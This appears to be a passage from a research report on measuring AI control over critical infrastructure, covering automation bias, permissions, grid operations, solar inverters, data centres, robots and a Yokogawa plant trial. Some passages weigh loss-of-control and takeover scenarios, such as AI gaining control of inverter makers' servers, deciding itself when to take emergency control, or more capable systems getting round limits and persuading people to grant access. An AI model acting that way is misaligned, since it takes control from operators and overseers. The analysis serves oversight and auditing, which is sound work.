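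Thapa and colleagues, in their review for CSIRO, call this a problem of control authority, which concerns whether people, the AI or an intruder determine what happens when a system is under stress or attack. They describe several ways people can lose effective control while keeping formal control. Operators may rely on the AI too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The AI may pursue its stated objective in a way the plant's engineers never intended, or pursue a different objective when conditions change. It may also act faster than anyone can check. Of the 226 sources they reviewed, they counted 40 as relevant to control authority, but they caution that such counts reflect what people have written about, not how often control fails.

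Experiments give a better idea of how strong automation bias can be. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. These students knew that the computer was sometimes wrong and that the gauges were always right. They responded to 59 per cent of the events the computer failed to point out, compared with 97 per cent among students who had no computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, they took it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted the recommendation.

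Automation bias also affects professionals, who have more training and more at stake than students in a laboratory. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

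*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes a smaller experiment, the one most like a control room, in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Participants checked less information than they needed to verify its diagnoses, and those who followed a false diagnosis checked especially poorly. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked more. None of these studies involved a working plant or a modern general-purpose AI, so their percentages can't be applied directly to a water company. But they are a reason not to assume that a person who approves a command has evaluated it.

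If an AI is nearly always right, a sensible operator will accept nearly everything it recommends. Whether the operator agrees out of good judgement or fatigue matters a great deal for safety but much less for measuring authority, because either way a tank, for example, ends up at the level the AI chose. The operator's reason for agreeing affects the outcome only when the AI recommends something harmful, and by then the operator may have spent years getting used to agreeing.

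Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment as the default for high-risk or irreversible actions. The owner deliberately limits the AI's authority, its connections and the harm it could do, through measures such as narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, ways to undo its actions and points at which a person must approve. Only the approval points depend on an operator's attention. They also want researchers to develop "envelopes" that specify what an AI may observe, recommend, modify or actuate, which is close to grading the four functions separately.

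### Contexts, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes similar restrictions for AI in general. It focuses on three things outside the AI system that people can restrict: deployment context, affordances and permissions. A deployment context combines a task with a setting, so transcribing an army's archives is a different context from helping the same army choose targets. Affordances are the means the system has of affecting the world, such as a network connection to a pump. Permissions are the actions that people have authorised it to take with those means.

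Affordances and permissions need separate entries because an AI may be able to do things it isn't permitted to do. At a waterworks, for example, an AI might be connected to a pump's controller so that it can read the motor's speed, but have no permission to change it. Many controllers can't check who sent a command. If this is one of them, the AI could change the speed anyway, and the owner would have to remove the connection or make it one-way to prevent that.

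Stix and her co-authors want officials to treat critical infrastructure as a high-stakes context and to examine how a failure there could spread to other systems. They say owners should grant an AI system an affordance only if the task needs it, and then keep permissions to the minimum. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

They chose these three things because an AI's capabilities and propensities (how it tends to behave in real use) are hard to assess. Researchers disagree about which ones could lead to a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, and at what level they become dangerous. There is also no agreed way to account for several of them acting together. A permission, by contrast, is usually a setting in a file or a clause in a contract, and two inspectors who read it should agree on what it allows. They can also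 test it in a replica of the plant by sending a forbidden command and checking that the controller rejects it. They would have to infer an AI's intentions from its behaviour, which might change outside the test.

Permissions are easier to record, but they show what an AI could do if it behaved badly, not how likely it is to behave badly. The record will also have gaps wherever the owner has lost track of a connection. Stix and colleagues acknowledge two longer-term weaknesses in their approach. Restrictions make AI less useful, so owners will have commercial reasons to loosen them, and more capable systems may get round the limits or persuade people to grant more access. Although the commercial pressure is a problem for safety, it helps measurement because each formal loosening can leave a dated record.

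### What an auditor would need to record

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, has assessors assign a level and also describe the type and extent of human supervision. Assessors can learn some of this without watching the system run. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes a pilot that rated AI agents by inspecting their code. Code inspection can show whether an agent has to wait for approval, but not whether the person who approves is paying attention.

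A system whose operator approves every recommendation would appear at level 5 on the 1978 scale. The auditor should record how many recommendations the operator received, what share the operator accepted, how long each approval took, and which readings the operator looked at first. An acceptance rate of 100 per cent is ambiguous by itself, because the AI's recommendations may all be good. If a change takes two minutes to check and the operator usually approves it in four seconds, the operator isn't checking it properly. The owner could also mix deliberately bad recommendations into a simulator session. If operators accept most of them, the auditor should keep level 5 as the formal grade and record the AI as the effective decision-maker.

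An AI that writes controller code can have great authority over a plant without being connected to it. An engineer reads the code, installs it and disconnects the laptop. The installation looks like level 4 because a person carried it out, but the code may then run the pump for ten years without anyone approving its commands. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a similar arrangement at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They asked whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of AI-written changes, and pointed out that reviewers judge changes one at a time and may miss their combined effect. Plants usually change their code much less often than software companies do, so volume may be less of a problem, but small changes could still accumulate over the years.

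The auditor would need to know what wrote the code, who reviewed it, what tests they ran, and whether the installed version is the one they reviewed. It also matters whether staff can restore the old version and whether a separate safety system limits what the new one can do. The entry should stay open as long as the code runs, even if the company has stopped using the AI that wrote it.

A system that only gives advice in normal conditions but takes direct control in an emergency needs two grades. It might be at level 4 on most days and at level 7 when the grid is failing and there is no time for human approval. If emergencies last ten hours a year, the AI has direct control for about 0.1 per cent of the time. Averaging over the year would make its authority look trivial, even though control matters most during those hours. The auditor should record both grades and what triggers the change.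 If the trigger depends on the AI's own assessment of the grid, the AI in effect decides when to take control.

The procedure for withdrawing an AI's emergency powers matters as much as the one for granting them. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public safety documents name an authority for expanding an AI's deployment but none for reducing it. A plant's emergency plan could have the same gap, so the auditor should ask who ends the AI's emergency powers, how they do it, and when staff last practised it.

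Security software can have authority over equipment even when no one thinks of it as a control system. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend an emulated plant with two water tanks. It can do nothing, restart a supervisory computer, restart one of the tank processes, or restart all the supervisory computers and controllers together. Official guidelines leave most such responses to people, but this agent acts without human approval, which puts it at level 7 or above.

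A restart can interrupt the process, and the agent has little information about whether it is a bad time for one. In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that the agent sees six counts of network traffic at each step, none of which is the depth of a tank. The best version performed almost as well as an agent that could see everything, but it relied on a model of how the intruder would behave, which a real plant might not have. Le and Stadler say that their work doesn't yet consider operational safety, which they plan to add.

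If a water company bought such an agent, its IT department might list it with the antivirus software, and a count of AI systems that change setpoints would leave it out. An auditor would need a list of every command the agent can send, the equipment each command stops, and the conditions in which stopping that equipment is dangerous. The auditor would also need to know whether anything independent of the agent blocks a restart in those conditions, how quickly a person could cancel a restart, and how long each past restart interrupted the water supply.

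## AI control in electricity and water supply

General-purpose AI is documented in electricity control rooms, where it advises the people who run the grid. Most of the software that controls electricity without waiting for a person is of other kinds, such as optimisers that schedule power stations, programs that bid battery capacity into electricity markets, and equipment makers' remote-control services. Some of this software uses machine learning and some does not, and figures for the capacity it controls seldom separate the two.

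### Advice for grid operators

Owners of power stations and power lines need the grid operator's agreement before they take equipment out of service for maintenance, because if too much is out at once, the rest may not be able to carry the load. The California Independent System Operator balances supply and demand for 80 per cent of the state and parts of Nevada, according to T&D World's *How AI Is Powering the Next-Gen Electric Grid*. It also coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Each day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment (Khuhro 2026, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*).

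AI agents now review these requests before the staff arrive. Each night they process more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, comparing them with past outages, checking their effect on the market and flagging anything unusual. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures, and another monitors critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

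It is harder to tell whether the system only advises in practice. Khuhro estimates that the human work takes about 40 hours a day across all teams, or less than three and a half minutes for each of the 700 requests. The agents take about a second. For the ISO to save much time, its reviewers will have to check most recommendations in less than three minutes, though they could spend longer on the difficult ones. Khuhro doesn't say how often reviewers overrule the agents or how often the agents miss a problem. Khuhro also has a commercial interest in the system, as an executive at OATI, which built it with the ISO.

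Khuhro counts requests but doesn't give the megawatts of outages that the agents review, or their share of the region's capacity.

Other control-room projects are earlier in development. At the 2026 conference session that Khuhro describes, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented a design in which AI agents look for overloaded lines, propose a remedy and test it with conventional engineering software. The researcher warned that language models make up categories of data and sometimes ignore instructions. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented a tool from another US national laboratory that uses an AI model to help operators interpret alarms. Such a tool cannot operate equipment, but it can influence which alarms operators act on.

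Sources disagree about whether utilities are moving towards giving AI direct control. *Market Insight*, by Verdantix, a research firm that advises companies, finds that utilities are adopting AI faster in forecasting and planning, while its use in real-time autonomous control remains limited. Lee writes that industrial companies, including electric grid operators, are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents at battery, solar and wind farms. Both could be right, because a company that runs a solar farm can take risks that a grid operator would not. Lee doesn't say how many sites are involved, and his company sells security monitoring to such sites.

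#### Dispatch and forecasting

Dispatch, the decision about how much each power station should produce, has been largely automatic for years. In California and other American electricity markets, optimisation software works out the cheapest safe combination of outputs about every five minutes and sends each station its target. Operators can intervene, but they don't approve each target. Within limits, the software controls most of the generation in its market.

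AI already dispatches almost all the electricity in these markets under the broad definition that CISA and its partner agencies use, but almost none if only systems that learn from data count.

Machine learning affects dispatch mainly through forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. If a model underestimates evening demand by 1,000 MW, the optimiser will schedule about 1,000 MW too little generation, and operators will have to call on reserves when the error appears. The model has no permission to command anything, but its output changes what power stations do without a person reviewing it. An assessor should record it as an input to automatic control and note how large an error the reserves could absorb. The California ISO is testing general forecasting models that would predict spare capacity across its whole region, but it is still comparing them with older methods.

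#### China's targets

In September 2025, China's national planning commission and energy administration called for at least five specialised large AI models to be in deep use across power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas by 2027. They also called for at least ten demonstration projects that others could copy, and a hundred typical applications. State Grid, the larger of the country's two main grid companies, serves more than 1.1 billion people, so a single model with real authority there could affect more people than all the American pilot projects combined.

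However, China's targets count models and projects, so a model that drafts maintenance reports would count as much as one that dispatches a province's power stations. China could meet all of its targets without outsiders learning how many megawatts AI dispatches or whether people approve its instructions.

### Batteries and virtual power plants

Owners of large batteries earn money by charging them when electricity is cheap and discharging them when it is expensive. Where prices change every five minutes, people struggle to keep up, so many owners leave the bidding to software. The software forecasts prices, decides how much charge to save for later and submits bids. The market operator's software accepts or rejects the bids and sends instructions to the battery. Nobody approves individual bids, which puts the bidding software at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. However, engineers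 limit how far the battery may charge or discharge, and the battery's own controls enforce those limits.

The Hornsdale Power Reserve, a battery in South Australia that uses Tesla's bidding software, can deliver 150 MW, or between 4 and 5 per cent of the state's record demand. At full power it runs down in less than an hour and a half. An AI that controlled the battery could worsen an existing problem on the grid, but it could not deprive the state of much electricity for long.

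By 2025 California had more than 15,000 MW of battery capacity, including batteries in homes and businesses, equal to nearly 30 per cent of the California ISO's record demand of about 52,000 MW. This is an upper limit on how much battery capacity algorithms could dispatch there, because some batteries follow a fixed timetable. The total also doesn't show which companies' software bids for the others. A better count would group batteries by bidding platform, because an error or a hostile instruction on one platform could reach every battery that uses it.

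A virtual power plant combines many small devices, such as home batteries, and runs them as if they were one power station. In a test on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California delivered an average of 535 MW for two hours, about 1 per cent of the California Independent System Operator's record demand. People chose the time of the test and the households had agreed to take part, but software sent the commands without asking each household again. The test didn't require AI, although an operator could use AI to decide when to call on the batteries.

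Companies that run virtual power plants can often control a wider range of solar equipment remotely than the grid operator can. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the engineering consultancy DNV for the industry association SolarPower Europe, found that these companies typically have access to both rooftop systems and large solar farms, while grid operators have no direct access to most rooftop systems. A survey limited to grid operators' control rooms would therefore miss most rooftop solar.

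### Solar inverters as a common control point

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to the alternating current that the grid uses. The inverter also determines when the system disconnects from the grid and how it responds to changes in the grid's voltage and frequency. Most makers offer a cloud service that lets owners monitor their panels' output on a phone. The maker can usually use the same connection to change settings, install new software, or start and stop the inverter. One company's servers can thus be a common control point for millions of inverters in different towns.

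DNV estimated that seven makers could each remotely manipulate more than 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in Europe, and that 13 could each manipulate more than 5 GW. These estimates depend most on three assumptions.

DNV assumed that anyone with remote access to an inverter can fully control it, because its own security assessments often found no effective restrictions. It acknowledged that many brands do limit access. Without figures on how many do, the assumption gives an upper limit on the control that remote access provides.

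It also assumed that 70 per cent of home and small commercial systems are connected to the internet. According to the study, nobody can determine the true share, but DNV thought it was probably above 90 per cent. The study then applied the 70 per cent figure to each maker's entire installed base, including large solar farms. This is hard to reconcile with the study's own list of who has access, in which makers usually lose direct access to a solar farm once it is running, although they still supply its software updates.

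DNV used inverter shipments from 2015 to 2023 because figures for each maker's installed capacity were not readily available. The shipments came to about 350 GW, more than the 337 GW of solar power that the study says Europe had in 2024. Some of the inverters must have sat in warehouses, replaced older ones or gone to places that the 337 GW figure leaves out.

The table shows how much the figures for the eight largest makers depend on the assumptions. The first column of figures is DNV's. The next gives 70 per cent of DNV's figure, and the last gives 70 per cent of its rooftop share only. The rooftop share is calculated on the simplifying assumption that each maker's business matches the European average of 65 per cent rooftop and 35 per cent solar farms.

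| Maker | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 (GW) | 70% of shipments (GW) | 70% of rooftop share (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 114 | 80 | 52 |
| Sungrow | 54 | 38 | 25 |
| SMA | 30 | 21 | 14 |
| SolarEdge | 25 | 18 | 11 |
| GoodWe | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| Fronius | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| Growatt | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| SofarSolar | 11 | 8 | 5 |

Six makers exceed 10 GW in the middle column, not the published seven. The same calculation for the smaller makers gives 12 above 5 GW, not the published 13. Rounding can't explain these differences, so the published counts need to be corrected or explained. If makers can reach only rooftops, the number above 10 GW falls to four, but Huawei would still control 52 GW, about 17 times the 3,000 MW reference incident that European grid planners use.

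That comparison exaggerates what Huawei could switch off, because the figures are for capacity, and solar panels produce nothing at night and less than their full rating for most of the day. The grid's tolerance for a sudden loss is also uncertain. DNV's simulations suggested that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have significant implications. But the study also describes the European grid as quite resilient to sudden losses, noting that frequency fell only slightly when the grid lost 2.66 GW of French nuclear generation in 2023. The more worrying simulations involved rapid changes in voltage, which also caused the 2025 Iberian blackout. SolarPower Europe withheld the detailed results from the public version for security reasons, so outsiders can't check the 3 GW figure.

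Politicians and lobbyists have turned these estimates into stronger claims. Groothuis (2025), a member of the European Parliament, stated in the parliamentary question *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* that six Chinese vendors control more than 219 GW and could shut down Europe's grid. DNV's shipment figures for the six largest Chinese makers add up to exactly 219 GW, so the claim seems to count every inverter shipped as remotely controlled. PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China* quotes the head of a European solar manufacturers' group, who compared more than 200 GW of capacity to over 200 nuclear power plants. The comparison greatly overstates the electricity at stake because nuclear plants, unlike solar panels, run at night. The group's members also compete with the Chinese companies.

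#### What governments did about it

DNV's study recommended limits on who may control large numbers of devices. SolarPower Europe proposed allowing such control only from companies in the EU or in countries with comparable security, much as EU law restricts where companies may send personal data. Lithuania had already passed a law in November 2024 to limit Chinese makers' remote access to its solar and wind plants.

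The European Commission has so far acted through its funding. In April 2026 it decided that EU-funded projects could not use inverters from high-risk countries. Pacheco (2026), in *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*, reports that an official named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and said the Commission had used classified and public evidence. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU rejected the accusation and warned against treating ordinary commercial technology as a security threat.

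The rule does not affect most of the equipment. It covers the power converters in batteries as well as solar inverters, but would affect only about 20 per cent of projects, according to an analyst in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects it to affect just over 21 GW of demand for solar inverters between 2027 and 2030, as Energy Global's *Wood Mackenzie* reports. That is about 5 GW a year, compared with S&P Global's figure of around 60 GW a year for Europe's current demand. Inverters already on roofs can stay, and an official told Pacheco that the decision was a "first step". In October an expert group advising the Commission recommended restrictions in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems, according to *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026).

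The United States also restricted new equipment in July 2026, when its communications regulator stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters that can communicate remotely, unless they receive special clearance. Three weeks later the regulator narrowed the rule to inverters that work in parallel with the grid, as Steptoe's *FCC substantially revises Covered List restrictions on foreign-produced power inverters* (2026) explains.

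These rules concern the countries that inverters come from, which is reasonable for governments worried about sabotage by another state, but they protect much less against an AI takeover. If a European installer replaced every Huawei inverter with one from the German company SMA, just as much capacity would depend on a single maker's servers, and an AI that gained control of those servers could exploit them wherever the company was based. Huawei alone supplied about a third of the inverters shipped to Europe over the nine years, and the EU's cap on any one unit's share of fast reserves doesn't apply to makers' software.

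None of the control that DNV describes requires AI. Manufacturers' staff write the updates and decide when to send them, and the inverters follow fixed rules between updates. An indicator should therefore list inverters as equipment that an AI could reach through a single company, but exclude them from the total for AI-mediated control. If a manufacturer let an AI agent manage its fleet or release updates without a person's approval, the capacity of its inverters should move into that total. This change could happen in a day, without new hardware, and roof owners might not notice.

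### Data centres that drop off the grid

AI data centres can also cause large swings in electricity demand, usually without an AI system deciding to do so. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, dropped off the grid. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traced the loss to the data centres' own protective equipment. Computers tolerate voltage dips poorly, so this equipment switches them to batteries or generators. Some of it also counts the dips and, after a set number, keeps the building on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

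A grid that suddenly loses demand has too much generation, so its frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 the rise was small enough for operators to correct without difficulty. These events have since grown. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure on another Virginia line led data centres to drop about 3,800 MW of demand, according to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Total demand fell nearly 4 per cent, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. The first data centres to disconnect pushed the voltage up, which made others disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

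This would be one of the largest entries by size in any inventory of computer-controlled power, but the AI models in the buildings did not control when the buildings disconnected or reconnected. The same thing would have happened if the computers had been running other software, such as payroll. NERC noted that cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites had caused similar losses, and its *Incident Review* (2026) examined the cryptocurrency cases separately.

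An indicator of AI control should therefore leave this load out, unless AI decides how much power a data centre uses. Suppose a company lets an AI agent schedule its computing, and the agent can pause a training run that uses 500 MW. The agent then controls 500 MW of demand. The indicator should count that demand and record any limit on how fast or how often the agent may pause the run. The same applies to any load that AI can switch between the grid and the backup generators. The rest of the data centre's load would still not count.

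Data centres' electricity demand is worth recording separately, because an AI that depends on the grid has a reason not to cause a blackout. The Virginia events showed that data centres using thousands of megawatts can leave the grid together and switch to backup power, which weakens that reason for as long as the generators have fuel. A useful record would give each data centre's demand, how long it can run without the grid, and who or what can disconnect it.

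Regulators are only now developing enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write them, with the first part due by the end of the year. PJM expects that requirements to stay connected during brief disturbances will follow in 2027. The standards should produce better data about the load, but they may not show which data centres let AI manage their load.

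### Treatment, pumping and leaks

Water companies use predictive software for treatment, pumping and finding leaks. A treatment works adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes particles clump together so that filters can catch them. The right dose depends on the condition of the river, which may change within hours of heavy rain. K-water, South Korea's state water company, says that AI sets the chemical doses at its Hwaseong works while staff supervise. This closed-loop treatment, which operates within limits, matters more to public health than most uses of AI in water because badly treated water can reach customers if later checks don't catch it.

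Dutch researchers reported in 2013 that about half of the water supply systems in the Netherlands used software that forecast demand and set the flow from the treatment works to match. The software adjusted its forecasts as people's habits changed and sent its settings to the controls without human intervention. An indicator should list such older, single-purpose software separately from general-purpose AI.

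Leak detection software usually only flags sounds or flow patterns that suggest a leak, and a crew decides whether to dig. Some companies also let software adjust valves itself, within limits, to reduce the pressure at night, when people use less water and high pressure mostly increases leakage. A mistake could leave upper floors without water until the pressure recovers.

These examples show what is possible, but they can't be added up to give the share of a country's water that AI controls. That share is better measured by people served or litres a day than by number of utilities, because utilities vary so much in size. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. More than nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer, and the few thousand larger ones serve about four fifths of the people. If every small utility bought an AI controller and no large one did, more than 90 per cent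 of utilities would have one, but most people's water would be unaffected. If only the 100 largest utilities bought one, the figure would be 0.2 per cent, even though they serve far more people than a typical utility.

Small utilities have few staff, so they have good reason to buy remote monitoring and control from a specialist. A thousand villages might then depend on the same company's software, as owners of rooftop solar panels depend on an inverter maker. Unlike electricity grids, the villages' water pipes are usually separate, so a failure in one village can't spread to the next. But a single fault or instruction in the shared software could still stop all the villages' pumps at once.

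Much of the advice that water operators get from AI may never appear in purchase records. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for AI that staff use at work without approval or documentation, including public chatbots they consult about faults. For example, the only operator on duty at a small waterworks might ask a chatbot how to treat unusually cloudy river water and then change the chemical dose accordingly. The company would own no AI and have none connected to its equipment, so a survey that asked managers what AI they had bought would miss this use. To find such cases, a survey would have to ask the operators themselves and promise not to share their answers with managers.

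## AI control in logistics and manufacturing

In 2025, factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots and had about 5 million in service, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, publishes these figures every year. They are the best-known count of machines that could do physical work for an AI, but most of these robots probably take no instructions from an AI.

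### What the robot count includes

The federation follows an international standard that defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose arm, or a similar device, that moves automatically along at least three axes. The definition doesn't require AI. A typical robot in a car plant welds the same seam hundreds of times a day, following movements that an engineer coded or recorded. If a car body arrives ten centimetres out of place, the robot may repeat the same movements and miss the seam.

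AI can direct some or all of a robot's work. A robot that empties a bin of loose parts may use a learned vision model to find the next part, then follow an ordinary program to grip and place it. In newer designs, a learned model turns camera images directly into movements and can attempt jobs that nobody programmed step by step. A separate AI system can also direct simple robots by deciding where each one goes. All of these count as AI-mediated control. A welding robot that repeats a fixed program doesn't count, unless an AI wrote the program or schedules the robot's work.

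The total of 5 million doesn't distinguish between these cases, and its growth is a poor guide to the growth of AI control. The International Federation of Robotics calculates the stock from past deliveries, assuming that each robot leaves service after 12 years. In 2025 the stock grew by about 400,000 while factories installed 600,000 robots, so about a third of the new robots replaced old ones. China has around 2 million industrial robots, and its five-year plan to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses such as robots, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). If Chinese factories replaced half of their robots with AI-directed ones, AI control would grow greatly while the count stayed the same.

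The count also leaves out most mobile robots, which are classed as service robots. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Pumps and valves aren't counted either, because they aren't robots, so a refinery run entirely by AI could add nothing to the total.

### Warehouses and ports

Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its robots worked in more than 300 buildings. Many of the robots are low, wheeled machines that slide under a stack of shelves and carry it to a worker. Amazon also announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements, and said it expected the model to cut their travel time by 10 per cent.

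Robots of this kind need little intelligence of their own because DeepFleet can plan their routes, so one model could direct a very large number of them. The million is only an upper limit on that number, because Amazon didn't say how many robots the model routed, and a count of robots deployed may include some that have since been retired.

If an AI sent every robot in a warehouse the wrong way, the warehouse would stop shipping orders. Staff would struggle to take over by hand, because the shelves are packed together with no aisles to walk down. But the robots can't climb a kerb or open a door, so the AI could delay parcels and do little else.

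Ports began to automate long before modern AI. A container terminal in Rotterdam has used driverless vehicles since 1993, and conventional software plans their routes. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, counted 53 automated terminals in 2021, with about 4 per cent of the world's container terminal capacity.

Many more ports have cranes that someone may be able to operate remotely. In 2024 the US Coast Guard said that Chinese-made cranes made up nearly 80 per cent of the ship-to-shore cranes at American ports, and that their design may allow remote control and programming. An indicator should treat these cranes like solar inverters, as equipment that an AI doesn't direct today but could reach through one company. It should also cover the records that ports rely on, because NotPetya disrupted Maersk's terminals without operating any cranes.

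### Driverless taxis and trucks

AI drives every driverless taxi, so the number of these vehicles is a fairly direct measure of AI control. In December 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, recalled just over 3,000 vehicles because their software sometimes let them pass stopped school buses. The Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide each had about 1,000 driverless taxis around then. All four companies planned to expand, so their fleets are probably larger now.

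Waymo carried out its recall by updating the cars' software remotely. This is a safety advantage because one correction can reach a whole fleet quickly, but a harmful update could spread just as fast.

Vehicles with the same design can also fail together without any update. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped in the street, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars can usually cross a junction with dead traffic lights but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe. So many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed. A count of vehicles doesn't show that the fleet depended on a small group of remote workers.

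Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. In spring 2025, the American company Aurora began carrying freight in Texas with a handful of trucks that had no driver. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Aurora said the observer would not drive, so the AI still drove the truck, but a person on board could again intervene. Aurora was aiming for hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The United States has millions of heavy trucks, so even several hundred driverless ones would carry a tiny share of its freight.

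### Two valves in a chemical plant

In January 2022 a learning system took control of two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, and operated them for 35 days. The system ran only part of one distillation column, but Yokogawa (2022), which makes industrial control systems, and JSR, which owns the plant, announced that AI had autonomously run a chemical plant for the first time. The companies published unusual detail about what the system controlled and what could stop it.

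The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Waste heat from other parts of the plant warms the column, and steam makes up any shortfall. The liquid inside has to stay near a target level or the quality of the butadiene suffers, and a sudden change in the weather can disturb that level. Neither conventional controllers nor more advanced software that predicts how a process will respond could manage the two valves well enough, so operators adjusted them by hand, day and night.

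The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and learns to favour the actions that score well. Practising on a real column would have been dangerous, so Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design data. Chai (2026), a Yokogawa executive, reported in the presentation *From Automation to Autonomy* that the AI needed only 30 to 40 rounds of practice.

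The companies gave the AI control gradually. They first compared its choices with past operating records, including records from times when something went wrong at the plant. The AI then recommended valve positions from live data, and operators typed them in, which is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In the 35-day trial, it set the valves itself while operators watched, which is about level 7.

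Several safeguards stayed outside the AI. The plant's main control system still ran the rest of the process and enforced interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Separate equipment handled emergency shutdowns and fires. Staff could switch the AI off, and they had planned what to do if it malfunctioned.

A limit of 5 per cent above or below the target level is harder to interpret. In Yokogawa's interviews with the plant's staff, *“A world's first” is now routine*, the staff say that the AI operates within this range and that they would like to narrow it to 2 per cent to steady the column further. This suggests that the range describes how closely the AI holds the level, and may not be a limit that the controller enforces. An auditor would need to know which is true.

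All the butadiene from the trial met the required standard, and operators hardly had to intervene. JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April, and the test continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the column had used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control, and that ENEOS Materials would adopt the system permanently. These results come from the seller and a satisfied customer, but the customer's three further years of use suggest that the system works well.

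The staff interviews also show how authority can shift. During the trial, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they wouldn't have considered. They had an off switch but felt they needed permission to use it. Staff now say the AI is 100 per cent reliable.

They also say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. But the ordinary control system could not automate these valves, so normal operation means adjusting them by hand. When ENEOS Materials adopted the AI, its head of production technology said the retirement of experienced staff was one of the industry's problems. As those people leave, the company may become less able to run the column manually.

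An AI that misused the two valves could spoil butadiene, waste steam or trigger a safe shutdown. It would have very little leverage over anyone, despite its high autonomy.

### How far learned control has spread

The Yokkaichi system has been in full operation for three years, according to Chai. The clearest increase in scale came in October 2025, when Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Fadhili, a large gas plant owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. This process removes corrosive and poisonous gases from natural gas so that it can be sold. As before, Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions. It introduced the agents in three phases. In early results, use of steam and of the chemical that absorbs the unwanted gases fell by 10 to 15 per cent. Yokogawa didn't report how much gas passes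 through the equipment the agents control, which is needed to estimate their leverage.

Learned control has since become a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced that the company would include AI functions in CENTUM, its main control system, from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an automatically written French news summary, reports that the AI runs inside the controller that already operates the plant's control loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual screens. It also reports that Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975.

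A count of AI control should include only the loops in which a trained model is running, so the 30,000 plants should not be added to it. Many of their systems are old, and some of the plants have presumably closed. An owner who buys the new version still has to train a model for a particular process and decide to switch it on. The 30,000 figure indicates how widely the product could spread among existing customers.

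Chai gives a rare breakdown of the controls at one company, an unnamed mining firm with more than 30 sites. The firm has 3,000 basic controllers, 1,500 controllers for on-off equipment, 100 advanced controllers and 10 real-time optimisers. Only some of the advanced controllers use neural networks, so AI accounts for at most about 2 per cent of the total if the optimisers are conventional. But the optimisers may set targets for hundreds of the controllers below them. If the firm replaced all ten with AI, AI's share of the total would barely rise, yet AI would influence much of the firm's production.

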